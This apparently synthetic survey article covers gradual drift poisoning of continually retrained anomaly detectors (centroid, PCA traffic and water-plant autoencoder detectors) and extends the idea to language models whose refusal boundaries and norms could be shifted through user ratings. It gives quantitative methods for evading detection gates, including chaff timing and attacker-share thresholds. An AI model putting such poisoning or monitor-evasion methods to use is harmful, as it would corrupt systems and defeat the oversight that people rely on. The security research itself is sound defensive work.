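# Gradual drift attacks on continually updated models and learned norms

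## How a model that keeps learning can be moved by its inputs

A gradual drift attack changes what a learning system has learned by using many small inputs, each of which the system accepts as normal, instead of one large input that it would reject. It works on systems that keep training after deployment, because whoever supplies the new data has some influence over what the system learns. Security researchers worked out the theory in the 2000s on anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data look like and flag anything far from it. Developers now update language models with user ratings, conversations and fresh web text in a roughly similar loop. This raises the question of whether users, publishers or other programs could shift what such a model asserts, values or declines to do.

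Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes a typical case in which an internet provider monitors its backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, floods of junk traffic meant to knock a victim offline. Its detector learns the main patterns in which traffic rises and falls, and raises an alarm when a measurement departs too far from them. Because traffic habits change, the operator retrains the detector every week on the past week's traffic, leaving out whatever the detector flagged. An attacker who plans a flood months ahead sends a little extra traffic along the route the flood will take, and raises the amount by a fixed percentage each week. With each retraining, the detector learns to treat larger swings on that route as normal. The eventual flood then resembles the traffic the detector was trained on, and Nelson found that such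 floods often went undetected on recorded traffic from a real research network.

Nelson called this the boiling frog method, after the folk tale in which a frog stays in slowly heated water until it cooks. Biologists today say that a real frog jumps out, though a few 19th-century experimenters reported otherwise.

### The update loop

The weekly routine in Nelson's case is an example of an update loop, which has four steps. First, data arrive, most of them from honest sources. Second, a test called the acceptance gate determines which of these data may enter training. Third, the operator trains the model on the accepted data, with or without older data. Fourth, the operator deploys the new model, which in many detectors also serves as the gate for the next round.

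The feedback arises in that last step. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, isolated this feedback in a deliberately simple detector. The detector places a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, classifies points inside it as normal and points outside as anomalous, and retrains only on points it has classified as normal. An attacker wants it to accept some point far outside the sphere.

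Suppose a one-dimensional detector stores ten values, all near 0, and accepts any new value within 1 of their average. An attacker wants it to accept a value of 3, which it would currently reject. The attacker first sends a value of 1, which the detector accepts and stores in place of one of the old values. This moves the average to about 0.1, so the detector now accepts values up to about 1.1. The attacker keeps sending values at the new limit until the average reaches 2, at which point the detector accepts 3.

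So this gate limits how far any one input can move the model, but not how far a long series can. If the operator instead froze the gate at its original position, every accepted value would lie between −1 and 1, so the average could never leave that range and the attacker could not move it to 3, however many inputs they sent. But the detector also could not follow legitimate change beyond that range.

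As the gate moves, it also starts to reject some honest data. Once the average in the example reaches 0.5, an honest value of −0.6 lies more than 1 away, so the gate discards it as an anomaly. The next round of training then lacks the data that would have pulled the average back. An operator may notice the rise in false alarms, which is one reason an attacker has to go slowly.

### Why operators update at all

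A frozen model would be immune to gradual drift attacks, but operators retrain because of concept drift, real change over time in the data that the model should follow. Lane and Brodley (1998), in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, measured how well a model performs after it stops learning. They built profiles of eight computer users from the commands they typed, so that a program could detect when someone else was at the keyboard. A profile that stopped learning after the first thousand tokens (commands and their switches) recognised one user's own behaviour 94.8% of the time over a record of 2,000 tokens, and 80.8% over a record of 15,000.

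Updating the profile did not reliably fix this. Lane and Brodley also tested a profile that added new sequences when its match to the user was worsening, but only if it already classed those sequences as normal. For the same user, it did worse than the frozen profile, recognising only 57.9% of the owner's behaviour over the longest record. They attributed the drop to this condition, which kept out new habits that the profile did not yet cover and narrowed the range of behaviour it classed as normal. For a different user, the updated profile recognised the owner better than the frozen one (96.5% against 82.9%), but when the experimenters spliced in commands from one other person, it detected them only 26.2% of the time, against 96.1% for the frozen profile. They chose these users to show extremes, so the figures do not indicate average performance. Still, the second user's profile lost most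 of its ability to detect that other person through ordinary updating, without anyone trying to corrupt it.

In malware detection the pressure to update is stronger, because the people who write malicious programs cause much of the drift themselves. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware classifiers, describes developers who submit early versions to public scanning services, read the results and rework the code until no scanner flags it. The usual remedy is to retrain periodically on new samples labeled by experts, which works but is slow and expensive. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests a less expensive routine that retrains only when a separate program detects drift. For attack detection in network traffic, *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls drift "permanent, partly adversarial",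 and freezing the model is impractical in both fields.

This gives the attacker cover, because honest change and a gradual drift attack can produce the same data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, set out the standard forms of drift. A sudden drift replaces one distribution with another at a single moment. In an incremental drift the data pass through a series of mixtures:

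(1 − α) · P₀ + α · P₁

Here P₀ is the old distribution, P₁ is the new one, and α rises steadily from 0 to 1. An attacker who supplies a fraction α of the stream, draws those inputs from P₁ and slowly raises α can produce exactly the mixture in the formula, at least until the attacker runs out of capacity. No statistical test on the inputs alone can then distinguish a real change in the users from an imitation of one. That requires information from outside the stream, such as who sent each input or which label a trusted person says is correct.

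Korycki and Krawczyk found that the drift detectors of their time all treated any drift as a real change in the source, and so did not account for injected data. They proposed a detector meant to withstand such data. They also pointed out that a false drift can do harm by triggering an unnecessary adaptation or by slowing the adaptation to a real change.

### What kind of attack this is

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three dimensions, and later work still uses their terms. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the model by changing its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model for mistakes it already makes. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack causes missed detections, so hostile input passes as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors of every kind that people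 stop using the system. The third is specificity, which ranges from an attacker who needs one particular input accepted to one for whom any input will do.

The gradual drift attack on a detector is a causative integrity attack, and usually a targeted one, since the attacker has a particular intrusion or flood in mind. It is a form of poisoning, which means supplying training data chosen to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Much poisoning is not gradual. Nelson's dissertation also covers an attack that made a spam filter unusable with hostile messages that were about 1% of the training set. This was an availability attack, and it did not need a series of retrainings. An attacker needs to work gradually when a gate would catch the data they want to insert. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that continuous training makes causative attacks easier and that gradual ones "may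 be difficult to detect".

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) use the terms of file permissions to describe a poisoning attacker's limited powers: the attacker can "append" to the training data but cannot "write" to them. For example, anyone can send requests to a public web server, but only its operator can alter the stored logs or the detector. Nelson's attacker can likewise add traffic from one point in the network, but cannot delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the operator's measurements.

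Studies of these attacks usually assume that the attacker knows a lot about the model. Kloft and Laskov let the attacker know the algorithm and the exact state of the model at all times. They argue that secrecy is a poor basis for security, and that anyone who can observe the same traffic as the detector can reconstruct most of what it has learned. Nelson compared attackers who know nothing about current traffic, attackers who see the traffic on their own link, and attackers who see all traffic on the network, including future traffic. The last is impossible in practice, but Nelson included it to find the limit of what such attacks could do. Full knowledge is probably too strong an assumption for language models, since an outsider rarely knows which conversations or web pages a developer will select for training.

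### From detectors to language models

A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to give it a skill, a style or a body of knowledge. It starts from the existing model and adjusts the weights, the numbers learned in training, so a developer can repeat it whenever new data come in.

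Preference tuning is fine-tuning that uses people's judgements. Users or paid raters mark a response as good or bad, or choose the better of two, and the developer trains the model to make well-rated responses more likely. Some developers first train a separate model to predict the ratings, then train the main model to get high predicted ratings. Others train on the comparisons directly. Unrestrained training for high ratings can make a model produce strange or degenerate text, so developers often keep a frozen earlier version, the reference model, and penalise the updated model for departing from it. They commonly measure the departure with the KL divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities that the two models assign to the same responses differ, and is zero when they agree completely.

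Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The refusal boundary is the line between what a model answers and what it declines. The model learns this boundary from examples, and further training can move it, including training that seems unrelated to refusals.

"Learned norms" means different things for a detector and a language model. A detector's norm is the region of data it treats as normal. In the simplest detectors, this region is defined by a centre and a radius, and an operator can measure how far the centre has moved. A language model's norms are the regularities in what it asserts, which values its answers favour and what it declines to do. These norms are spread across billions of weights and have no centre to track, so a developer can detect a shift only by asking the model test questions and comparing its answers over time,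 and can miss shifts in norms that the questions don't cover.

The taxonomy applies to chatbots with little change. Poisoning the training data so that a model answers requests it should decline is an integrity attack, and poisoning them so that it declines ordinary requests would be an availability attack. A jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals, is exploratory because it does not change the model. Persuading a chatbot over a long conversation does not change its weights either. The conversation becomes part of an update loop only if the developer later trains on it, or if the system stores notes from it and consults them in later sessions.

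### Four quantities for comparing cases

Whether small inputs add up to a large shift depends mainly on four things, and systems that look alike can differ greatly in them.

The attacker's share, written ν, is the fraction of incoming training data that the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues assumed the attacker controls all of it, which simplifies the mathematics but usually overstates the threat. Kloft and Laskov showed that a cap on ν can strictly limit how far the attacker can move the model. The important figure, however, is the attacker's share of the data that bears on the target. A thousand accounts may be a tiny fraction of a chatbot's users, but they could supply most of the ratings on an obscure topic.

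Systems differ in how strict their acceptance gate is and, more importantly, in whether it changes as the model learns. When a detector screens its own training data, an attacker who shifts the detector also shifts what it will accept next. Developers of language models often select data with fixed rules, separate classifiers or human reviewers, and these do not change merely because the model does. If the developer lets the current model grade its own future training data, changes in the model again affect which data it accepts.

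The training window is the set of past data that still influences the current model. In Nelson's case it is one week, so by the third week of an attack the last clean week has dropped out of training. A long memory makes the model harder to move. Kloft and Laskov found that when the detector remembers everything, the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move it, but when the window is finite, the number grows only in proportion to that distance. A long memory also slows the model's response to legitimate changes in the data. A language model has no literal window, because its weights retain traces of old data, though later training can overwrite them. Some developers use replay, which mixes stored earlier examples into new training, to preserve old behaviour.

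The last of the four quantities is how strongly honest data pull the model back toward the old norm. If ordinary users keep supplying data that reflect that norm, each update undoes part of the attacker's work, and the model may settle short of the attacker's target. If the gate has begun to reject those data, or if honest users seldom raise the subject, little counteracts the attack. This quantity is likely the hardest of the four to estimate for a language model, because it depends on what the model would have learned from honest data about the exact question the attacker chose.

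*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a learner that receives a sequence of tasks, and classifies attackers by how many tasks they poison, how much they may alter each time, and whether their changes include a consistent shift. In these terms, a gradual drift attack makes a small change in the same direction to every task. One of the paper's convergence guarantees covers attackers whose number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks, so it does not apply to this kind of attack.

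## How far an attacker can drag a running average

The detector in the earlier example also works on data with more than one coordinate. Its centre c is the mean of n training points, and it raises an alarm when a new point x is more than a fixed radius r from the centre, so that ‖x − c‖ > r. The accepted region is an interval in one dimension, a disc in two and a ball in three or more. According to Kloft and Laskov, engineers have used such centroid detectors on network intrusions, wireless sensors and jet engine vibrations, and the detectors run quickly enough for fast network links.

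The mathematics of dragging the centre grew out of work on email viruses. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Nelson's 2005 thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. Nelson had helped build a program that learned what users' normal outgoing email looked like, and later wrote that the team had never considered that hostile messages might get into the program's training data. The program drew a more complicated boundary than a sphere, but Nelson analysed the sphere because the mathematics was easier.

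Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that lies outside the ball. Let a be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the original centre c₀ toward A. After i attack points, the relative displacement is

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

The product with a keeps only the movement toward the target, and dividing by r expresses it in radii. If the centre moves straight toward A, the detector accepts A once D equals the original gap, in radii, between A and the edge of the ball. In the earlier example, the detector accepted values within 1 of 0 and the attacker wanted it to accept 3, so the gap is 2.

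### The best point to send

If the new mean covers N points, adding x moves the centre by (x − c)/N. The detector discards any x farther than r from the centre, and only movement along a helps the attacker. Among the points that the detector accepts, the one that gains most is therefore

x = c + r · a

The attacker's best point lies on the edge of the ball, directly toward the target, A. Any sideways component would use up some of the permitted distance without bringing the centre closer to A. The ball then moves slightly toward A, so the new best point lies slightly farther out.

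Each attack point raises D by at most 1/N, wherever the centre is, so taking the largest possible step now doesn't reduce what the attacker can gain later. How far a long series of attack points can raise D depends on how N changes.

### Keeping all the data

If the detector never deletes anything, N grows with every point. The first attack point adds 1/(n + 1) to D, the second adds 1/(n + 2), and so on. This sum grows more and more slowly, and Kloft and Laskov give the bound as

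D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), which means i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

If the training set starts with n = 1,000 points and the target is D = 2 radii away, the attacker needs to add about 6,389 points. Each additional radius of distance multiplies the final size of the training set by about 2.7, so distant targets quickly become impractical.

Nelson's original version also covered a detector that retrains only T times during the attack, on batches of new data. The attacker must then decide how many points to put in each batch. Nelson showed that this is equivalent to stacking T blocks so that they lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best plan makes the total amount of training data grow by the same factor at every retraining, and the number of attack points is at least

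n(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − n

A single retraining can move the centre by less than one radius, however many points the attacker sends, so reaching D = 2 takes at least three retrainings. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 26,000 points to do it in three retrainings and about 8,300 to do it in ten. The total falls toward 6,389 as the number of retrainings grows, so spreading the attack out reduces the data needed, even if the attacker doesn't care about being noticed.

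Nelson acknowledged that a detector with such a long memory adapts poorly to honest change.

### A fixed window

An operator can keep the detector adaptable by limiting it to n stored points, so that it deletes one whenever it adds one. Kloft and Laskov compared four rules for choosing which point to delete.

The average-out rule subtracts a point equal to the current mean, so the program needs to store only the mean itself. N then stays at n, every attack point adds exactly 1/n, and

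D = i/n

The attacker now reaches D = 2 with 2,000 points instead of 6,389. The random-out rule deletes a random stored point, which on average equals the mean, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

The oldest-out rule deletes the point that has been in the window longest, as a sliding window usually does. Working through the update rule shows that it is easier to attack than average-out, although Kloft and Laskov treated the two as equivalent because the attacker knows in advance what the detector will delete in both cases. Early on, the deleted points are honest ones near c₀, behind the moving centre, so deleting them adds to the forward push from each new point. After i attack points, up to the first n, D is roughly e^(i/n) − 1, so it reaches about 1.72 after one full window, compared with 1 for average-out. Later the speed settles at about two radii per window, twice that of average-out.

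The following table gives the approximate number of attack points needed when n = 1,000 and the attacker supplies all new data.

| Target D | All data kept | Average-out or random-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

A long memory makes a very large difference when the target is distant but almost none when it is just outside the ball, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line at first.

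The nearest-out rule deletes the stored point closest to the new one. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, although the rule seems safer because a new attack point should mostly replace an earlier one beside it and so gain little. They could not derive a formula for this rule, so they simulated it with 100 stored points in 2 to 100 dimensions, using a program to search at each step for the point with the largest immediate gain. The centre moved faster in higher dimensions. In a few dimensions its displacement was comparable to that of a detector that keeps everything, but in 100 dimensions it exceeded that of average-out.

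Their explanation is based on the cell around each stored point, which is the set of positions closer to it than to any other stored point. A new point replaces the stored point whose cell it lands in, so the size of the cell limits how far each replacement can move the centre. If n equal cells fill a ball of radius r in d dimensions, each has a radius of about r · n^(−1/d). For 100 points, that is a tenth of r in two dimensions and over 95% of r in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, even the nearest stored point is far away, so replacing it moves the centre almost as much as replacing any other.

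### A cap on the attacker's share

All these results assume that honest data stop arriving once the attack starts. Kloft and Laskov then modeled a stream in which each point comes from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from an honest source whose mean stays at c₀. They used the average-out rule and at first assumed that the detector accepts every honest point.

When the centre has moved by D, an attack point still pushes it forward by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, D radii behind the centre and pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

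[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

The push stays constant while the pull grows with D, and they cancel at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

Starting from zero, the expected displacement rises toward this value but never exceeds it. With ν = 5% the limit is about 0.053, so the attacker never gets near D = 2, however long the attack lasts. Random variation does not change this, because for a window of 1,000 points, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.024.

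The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack points per honest point. To hold the centre D radii from its honest position, an attacker must keep sending D points for every honest one. For D = 2, the attacker would have to supply two-thirds of all incoming data.

The limit does not depend on the window size. Using a longer window, or keeping all the data, would only make the centre take longer to reach it. With ν = 5% and n = 1,000, the centre covers 99% of the possible distance within 5,000 incoming points, about 250 of them from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a simulation with 500,000 incoming points and a window of 100,000, and the centre's average path closely followed the predicted curve.

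### False alarms and the stop rule

In practice, as the earlier example showed, a moving ball starts to exclude honest points on the side away from the target. Those points would have pulled the centre back hardest.

Suppose, for example, that honest values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and r = 1. With the centre at D, the detector rejects honest values below D − 1, which is a fraction D/2 of them. The accepted values average D/2, so they are on average half as far behind the centre as the full set would be. The total honest pull becomes (1 − ν)D(2 − D)/4 instead of (1 − ν)D. This pull is strongest at D = 1 and weakens beyond that. An attacker with a 5% share can now hold the centre at about 0.11 instead of 0.053. If the attacker's share is above 20%, the push exceeds the pull at every position, and the centre keeps moving until it reaches the target. If the detector accepted all honest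 values, a 20% share would move the centre only 0.25 radii.

Kloft and Laskov therefore added a stop rule. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest points, the operator restores a safe earlier state, and in Kloft and Laskov's technical report also suspends learning for a time. Under this rule the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The 1 − α in the denominator accounts for the discarded honest points, which no longer affect the average, and the α(1 − ν) in the numerator accounts for the remaining honest points lying further forward on average. All honest points average zero, and each lies within one radius of c₀, so discarding a fraction α of them can shift the sum of the rest forward by at most α. Setting α to zero recovers ν/(1 − ν).

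For an attacker with a 5% share, the bound is 0.058 when α is 0.5% and 0.17 when α is 10%. A strict threshold keeps the bound close to its value if the detector accepted all honest data. The proof also requires honest data to be symmetric around c₀ along the direction of attack, so that restoring the earlier state does not itself help the attacker.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), and gave more detail in the 2012 journal version. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The hostile data were 69 attack requests from 20 exploits (programs that take advantage of known software flaws) in a standard security-testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences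 it contained. This gives about 16.8 million possible coordinates, but 250 directions captured 99% of the variation.

In the first experiment the attacker controlled all new data. The detector started with 250 normal requests and a radius that produced false alarms on 0.1% of them. It used the nearest-out rule, which Kloft and Laskov chose because the other rules were trivial to attack. For every exploit, the attacker succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the window, or fewer than 90 requests.

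The centre moved in proportion to the number of attack points, as predicted, but at about half the average-out speed. An attacker can send only valid requests, and these rarely match the mathematically best point. The theory leaves out this restriction, so it overstates what the attacker can do.

The exploits were easy targets because they lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball. At these distances, a fixed window weakens the defense little, because an attacker would have needed only about 10% more attack points against a detector that kept all its data. The exponential bound, the most reassuring part of the early theory, would have added little protection against any of the 20 exploits.

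A cap on the attacker's share does matter at this range. Solving the limit for ν gives the smallest share that can reach a target at distance D:

ν = D/(1 + D)

Kloft and Laskov calculated this critical share for each exploit, using 1,000 normal requests to set the centre, and got values from 5.5% to 15.2%. (The text of the journal version gives a looser range of 5 to 20%.) They then simulated attacks on an average-out detector for the two extremes. For the farthest exploit, with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, the attack succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. For the nearest, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. The formula was accurate to within about a percentage point in these tests, which used traffic from one server and drew the honest requests from a fixed pool.

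A critical share of 15% protects a busy site better than a quiet one. Kloft and Laskov argued that generating enough traffic to attack a highly visible site would be exorbitantly expensive. Their own server received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker would have to add about 2,600 a day for the farthest exploit and about 840 for the nearest, which a single computer could send in minutes. The operator also cannot directly set ν, the attacker's share of traffic, because it depends on how much honest traffic arrives. Kloft and Laskov considered a limit on traffic share insufficient by itself because it is a passive protection.

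They tested the stop rule on the same data. The threshold must be high enough that learning isn't suspended almost permanently, but low enough to stop an attack. They measured the highest false alarm rates under various attacker's shares and chose a threshold of 0.5%, compared with a normal rate of 0.1%. This threshold barely changes the critical shares. The rule protects against the runaway case, in which the detector loses most of its honest data, but does not guarantee protection from a strong attacker with a nearby target. For ν = 16%, the bound is at least 0.19 however strict the threshold, and the farthest exploit was only 0.18 radii away.

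The rule also requires a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov measured it on 500 requests that they knew to be normal, where 0.5% amounts to two or three alarms. For real use, they suggested collecting incoming data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the rate before training on that data. An operator would still need human review or a trusted set of normal data to tell which alarms were false.

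Legitimate change in the data also raises the false alarm rate, so the rule may suspend learning just when the detector most needs to adapt. An attacker who wants the detector to become outdated could trigger the rule deliberately. Statistical tests for slow drift try to distinguish legitimate change from an attack by checking more than whether a single number crosses a threshold.

### How far the assumptions hold

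The share limit depends on the mean of the honest data staying the same. If honest traffic changes, the attacker's push and the honest pull still balance, but around the new honest mean. The detector can then end up much farther from c₀ than ν/(1 − ν). If targets are as close as these exploits were, an ordinary change in traffic could bring one inside the ball even without an attacker.

A more serious problem arises if honest data follow the model. Suppose the honest mean moves a fraction β of the way with the centre. An honest point then lies only (1 − β)D behind, and the limit becomes

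ν / ((1 − ν)(1 − β))

With ν = 5% and β = 0.9, this is 0.53 instead of 0.053. Visitors to a website have little reason to adjust their requests to a detector they never see. People who repeat a chatbot's answers online could supply honest data that shifts with the model, though β is unknown in that case.

The assumption that the attacker knows the model matters less. An attacker who is unsure where the edge of the ball lies can aim for a point at, say, 80% of the radius. If the attacker's estimate of the centre is good enough for the detector to accept such points, each one moves the centre 80% as far, and the share limit also falls to 80%. This uncertainty slows the attack by a constant factor but doesn't change the form of the results. An attacker who cannot estimate the direction of the target at all gains nothing, and this is a real possibility with a complex model.

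Kloft and Laskov also kept the radius fixed, which they considered realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at alarms. If the detector learned its radius from the data, the attacker could shift the radius as well as the center. Even with a fixed radius, a larger ball lets the attacker take longer steps and leaves the target closer to its edge, while a smaller one produces more false alarms.

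Kloft and Laskov showed that the results for a single sphere carry over to kernel methods, which map the data into another space where a sphere can correspond to a complicated region of the original data. The attacker may be unable to construct an input that maps to the best attack point in that space, so the bounds may overstate how far the attacker can move the average. Some kernels also lack the symmetry that the proof for the stop rule requires.

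If a system keeps a separate centre for each type of request, the limit applies to each centre, and ν is the attacker's share of the requests of that type.

All the results also concern the mean, which weights every accepted point equally. Estimators based on the median respond differently to a minority of extreme points. The formulas do not apply to neural networks, which have no single centre, and there is less evidence about them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied corrupted training data for industrial detectors much less than evasion of trained ones. The studies it cites on poisoning neural detectors in that field concern models that learn online, whereas many plants build or periodically refresh their models from archived records.

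## Slow poisoning across retraining cycles in real detectors

The traffic detector in the internet provider example uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most, instead of enclosing normal data in a ball. The bounds for a moving average therefore don't apply to it, and Nelson had to measure by experiment how far an attacker could corrupt it. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on neural networks that monitor industrial plants and on face recognition systems that update themselves.

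### How the traffic detector works

Abilene, the American research network whose traffic Nelson used, had 12 sites where traffic entered and left. The traffic from one site to another is called a flow, and Abilene had 144 flows, counting traffic that entered and left at the same site. An operator cannot easily measure flows inside the network, but can read the total volume on each link. Abilene had 54 such totals, so each five-minute reading is a point in 54-dimensional space.

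Most links become busy and quiet at similar times, so these points lie close to a flat region with far fewer dimensions than the full space. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. In Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation.

The detector treats movement along these directions as normal. From each new reading x it subtracts the average c, then removes the part that lies along the normal directions. The remainder is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when

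‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here P is the operation that removes the normal part, and Q is a threshold calculated from the training data.

A flood on one flow adds traffic to every link on its route, which pushes the reading in a fixed direction. If φ is the angle between that direction and the flat region of normal traffic, a push of length s adds a residual of s · sin φ. The whole push shows up in the residual at 90° but only half of it does at 30°, so a flood at 30° can be twice as large before the detector flags it. At 10°, it can be nearly six times as large.

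Nelson calculated how much residual an extra unit of traffic produced on each flow over 24 weeks of clean data. For 99% of the flows, the median was above one unit, which is possible because a unit of traffic counts once on every link it crosses. The exceptions were two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay so close to the normal directions that the detector could miss large floods on them without any poisoning. To target any other flow, an attacker has to turn the normal directions toward that flow.

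### Turning the normal directions

Nelson's attacker does this with chaff, extra traffic whose only purpose is to mislead the detector. PCA subtracts the average before measuring variance, so a constant stream of chaff would leave the directions unchanged. The chaff has to vary, and its timing matters as well, because the variance of a sum is

Var(x + a) = Var(x) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(x, a)

Suppose the traffic x on a link has a standard deviation of 10 units and the chaff a has a standard deviation of 5. If the chaff comes at random times, the covariance is zero and the total variance rises from 100 to 125. If the chaff rises and falls exactly with the existing traffic, the variance rises to 225, an increase five times as large.

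The most practical of Nelson's schemes uses this effect. The attacker watches the link they control, sends no chaff while its traffic is below average, and sends more the further the traffic climbs above average. Nelson also approximated the best plan for an attacker who sees the whole network and can add chaff anywhere. That plan put all the chaff on the target flow, even though the largest flows mostly determine the normal directions.

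In the one-week tests, Nelson trained the detector on a week of traffic that included chaff. He then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals of a test week. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%, or 38% if the attacker knew all the traffic on the network. It missed 50% when the increase was about 18%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), a short early report on the same work, gave a slightly lower rate of 24% for a 10% increase.

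With 20% extra traffic, the detector's average performance was close to random guessing across the whole range of thresholds, so an operator could not have solved the problem by choosing a different one. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that increasing the number of normal directions did not help. One likely reason is that an added direction may point toward the poisoned flow.

### Spreading the chaff over several weeks

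A sudden 18% rise in traffic might attract an operator's attention, so Nelson also tested the boiling frog method. The attacker adds slightly more chaff each week, while the operator retrains the detector on the past week's unflagged traffic.

The share of missed floods rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks when traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week. With 15% weekly growth, it rose above 70% in three weeks, and even with 2% it passed 50% within ten weeks.

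The gate rejected only about 5% of the chaff when growth was 5% a week or less. At 15% it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same low level, because the detector had by then learned from so much chaff. (A version built on robust statistics did the opposite and rejected more chaff as the faster attacks went on.)

The shape of the accepted region partly explains why the gate was so weak. Unlike a centroid detector, which caps the effect of every input, the PCA detector limits only the residual, so it accepts any amount of movement along the normal directions. Once those directions have turned slightly toward the target flow, part of the next week's chaff lies along them and no longer counts as unusual, so the attacker can send more.

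Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, close to the 18% that the one-week attack needed for the same result. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data, but it suggests that spreading the attack over several weeks saves the attacker little traffic. The fastest schedule was also the most successful after three weeks, even though the gate rejected more of its chaff. Slow growth was therefore hardly necessary to get past this detector's gate. It would mainly help the attacker avoid a person or a separate program that monitors traffic for sudden changes in volume.

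The multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Nelson modeled each Abilene flow as a sum of regular cycles, with periods from 90 minutes to a week, and added random noise and occasional harmless surges. Apart from this randomness, the simulated traffic stayed the same from week to week. The real record covered about six months, but its traffic changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack.

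Nelson argued that steady traffic is the ideal case for the detector, so an attack that works there probably also works in practice. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Changing traffic makes poisoning harder to notice, but it could also turn the normal directions away from the target again. An attacker also has less reason to poison a detector that often fails on its own.

### Neural detectors in a water plant

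In an industrial plant, physical laws link the readings of different sensors. If a pump is filling a tank, for example, the water level should rise. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested whether an attacker could slowly poison a neural network that had learned such relationships. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a short sequence of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the sequence from them. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs from the actual readings by more than a threshold.

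The attacker in these tests controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, but must send the same false readings to the detector and the computer that runs the plant. For instance, the attacker can report a low water level in a full tank to make the plant keep filling it until it overflows. The detector periodically retrains on new readings, but only those that raised no alarm.

The simpler of the two poisoning methods is interpolation. The attacker knows both the normal signal and the false signal they want to send, so they look for a series of signals in between. Each must be close enough to what the detector has already learned to pass the gate, and after each retraining the attacker can move closer to the target. If the steps are too large, the detector flags the poison. If the poison distorts the model too much, the detector starts to flag clean data, and the attacker has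 to let in more clean data before continuing. The second method uses calculus to estimate how each change in the poison would alter the trained network's error on the target signal.

Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks recorded at a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Neither method could hide any of them at full size. The methods hid four when the attacks were reduced to between about a third and 70% of their original size, but one of these reduced attacks was already below the alarm threshold and needed no poison. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth.

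The size of the false readings was one obstacle. Most of the ten attacks pushed a sensor far beyond any value in the training data, in one case to 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. Similarly, in tests on artificial wave signals, both methods could hide a false rise at the bottom of a wave, where the reading stayed within the normal range, but not a sizeable rise above the wave's peak.

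Kravchik and Shabtai also suggested two reasons that concern the model itself. Physical processes give the data a strong internal structure, so a false reading on one sensor conflicts with the others. They also thought the small network had too few parameters to learn a false pattern without getting worse at reconstructing normal ones.

### A second test with the opposite result

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai largely reversed this conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). They tested seven of the ten attacks and varied how many consecutive readings the autoencoder processed at once. The table below gives the number of poisoned samples that interpolation needed, where each sample is a long stretch of false readings. "Failed" means that the method found no solution in 300 attempts.

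| False water level | Alarm threshold | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1, raised slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tank 1, set high | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Tank 1, set very low | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Tank 3, set very high (first case) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
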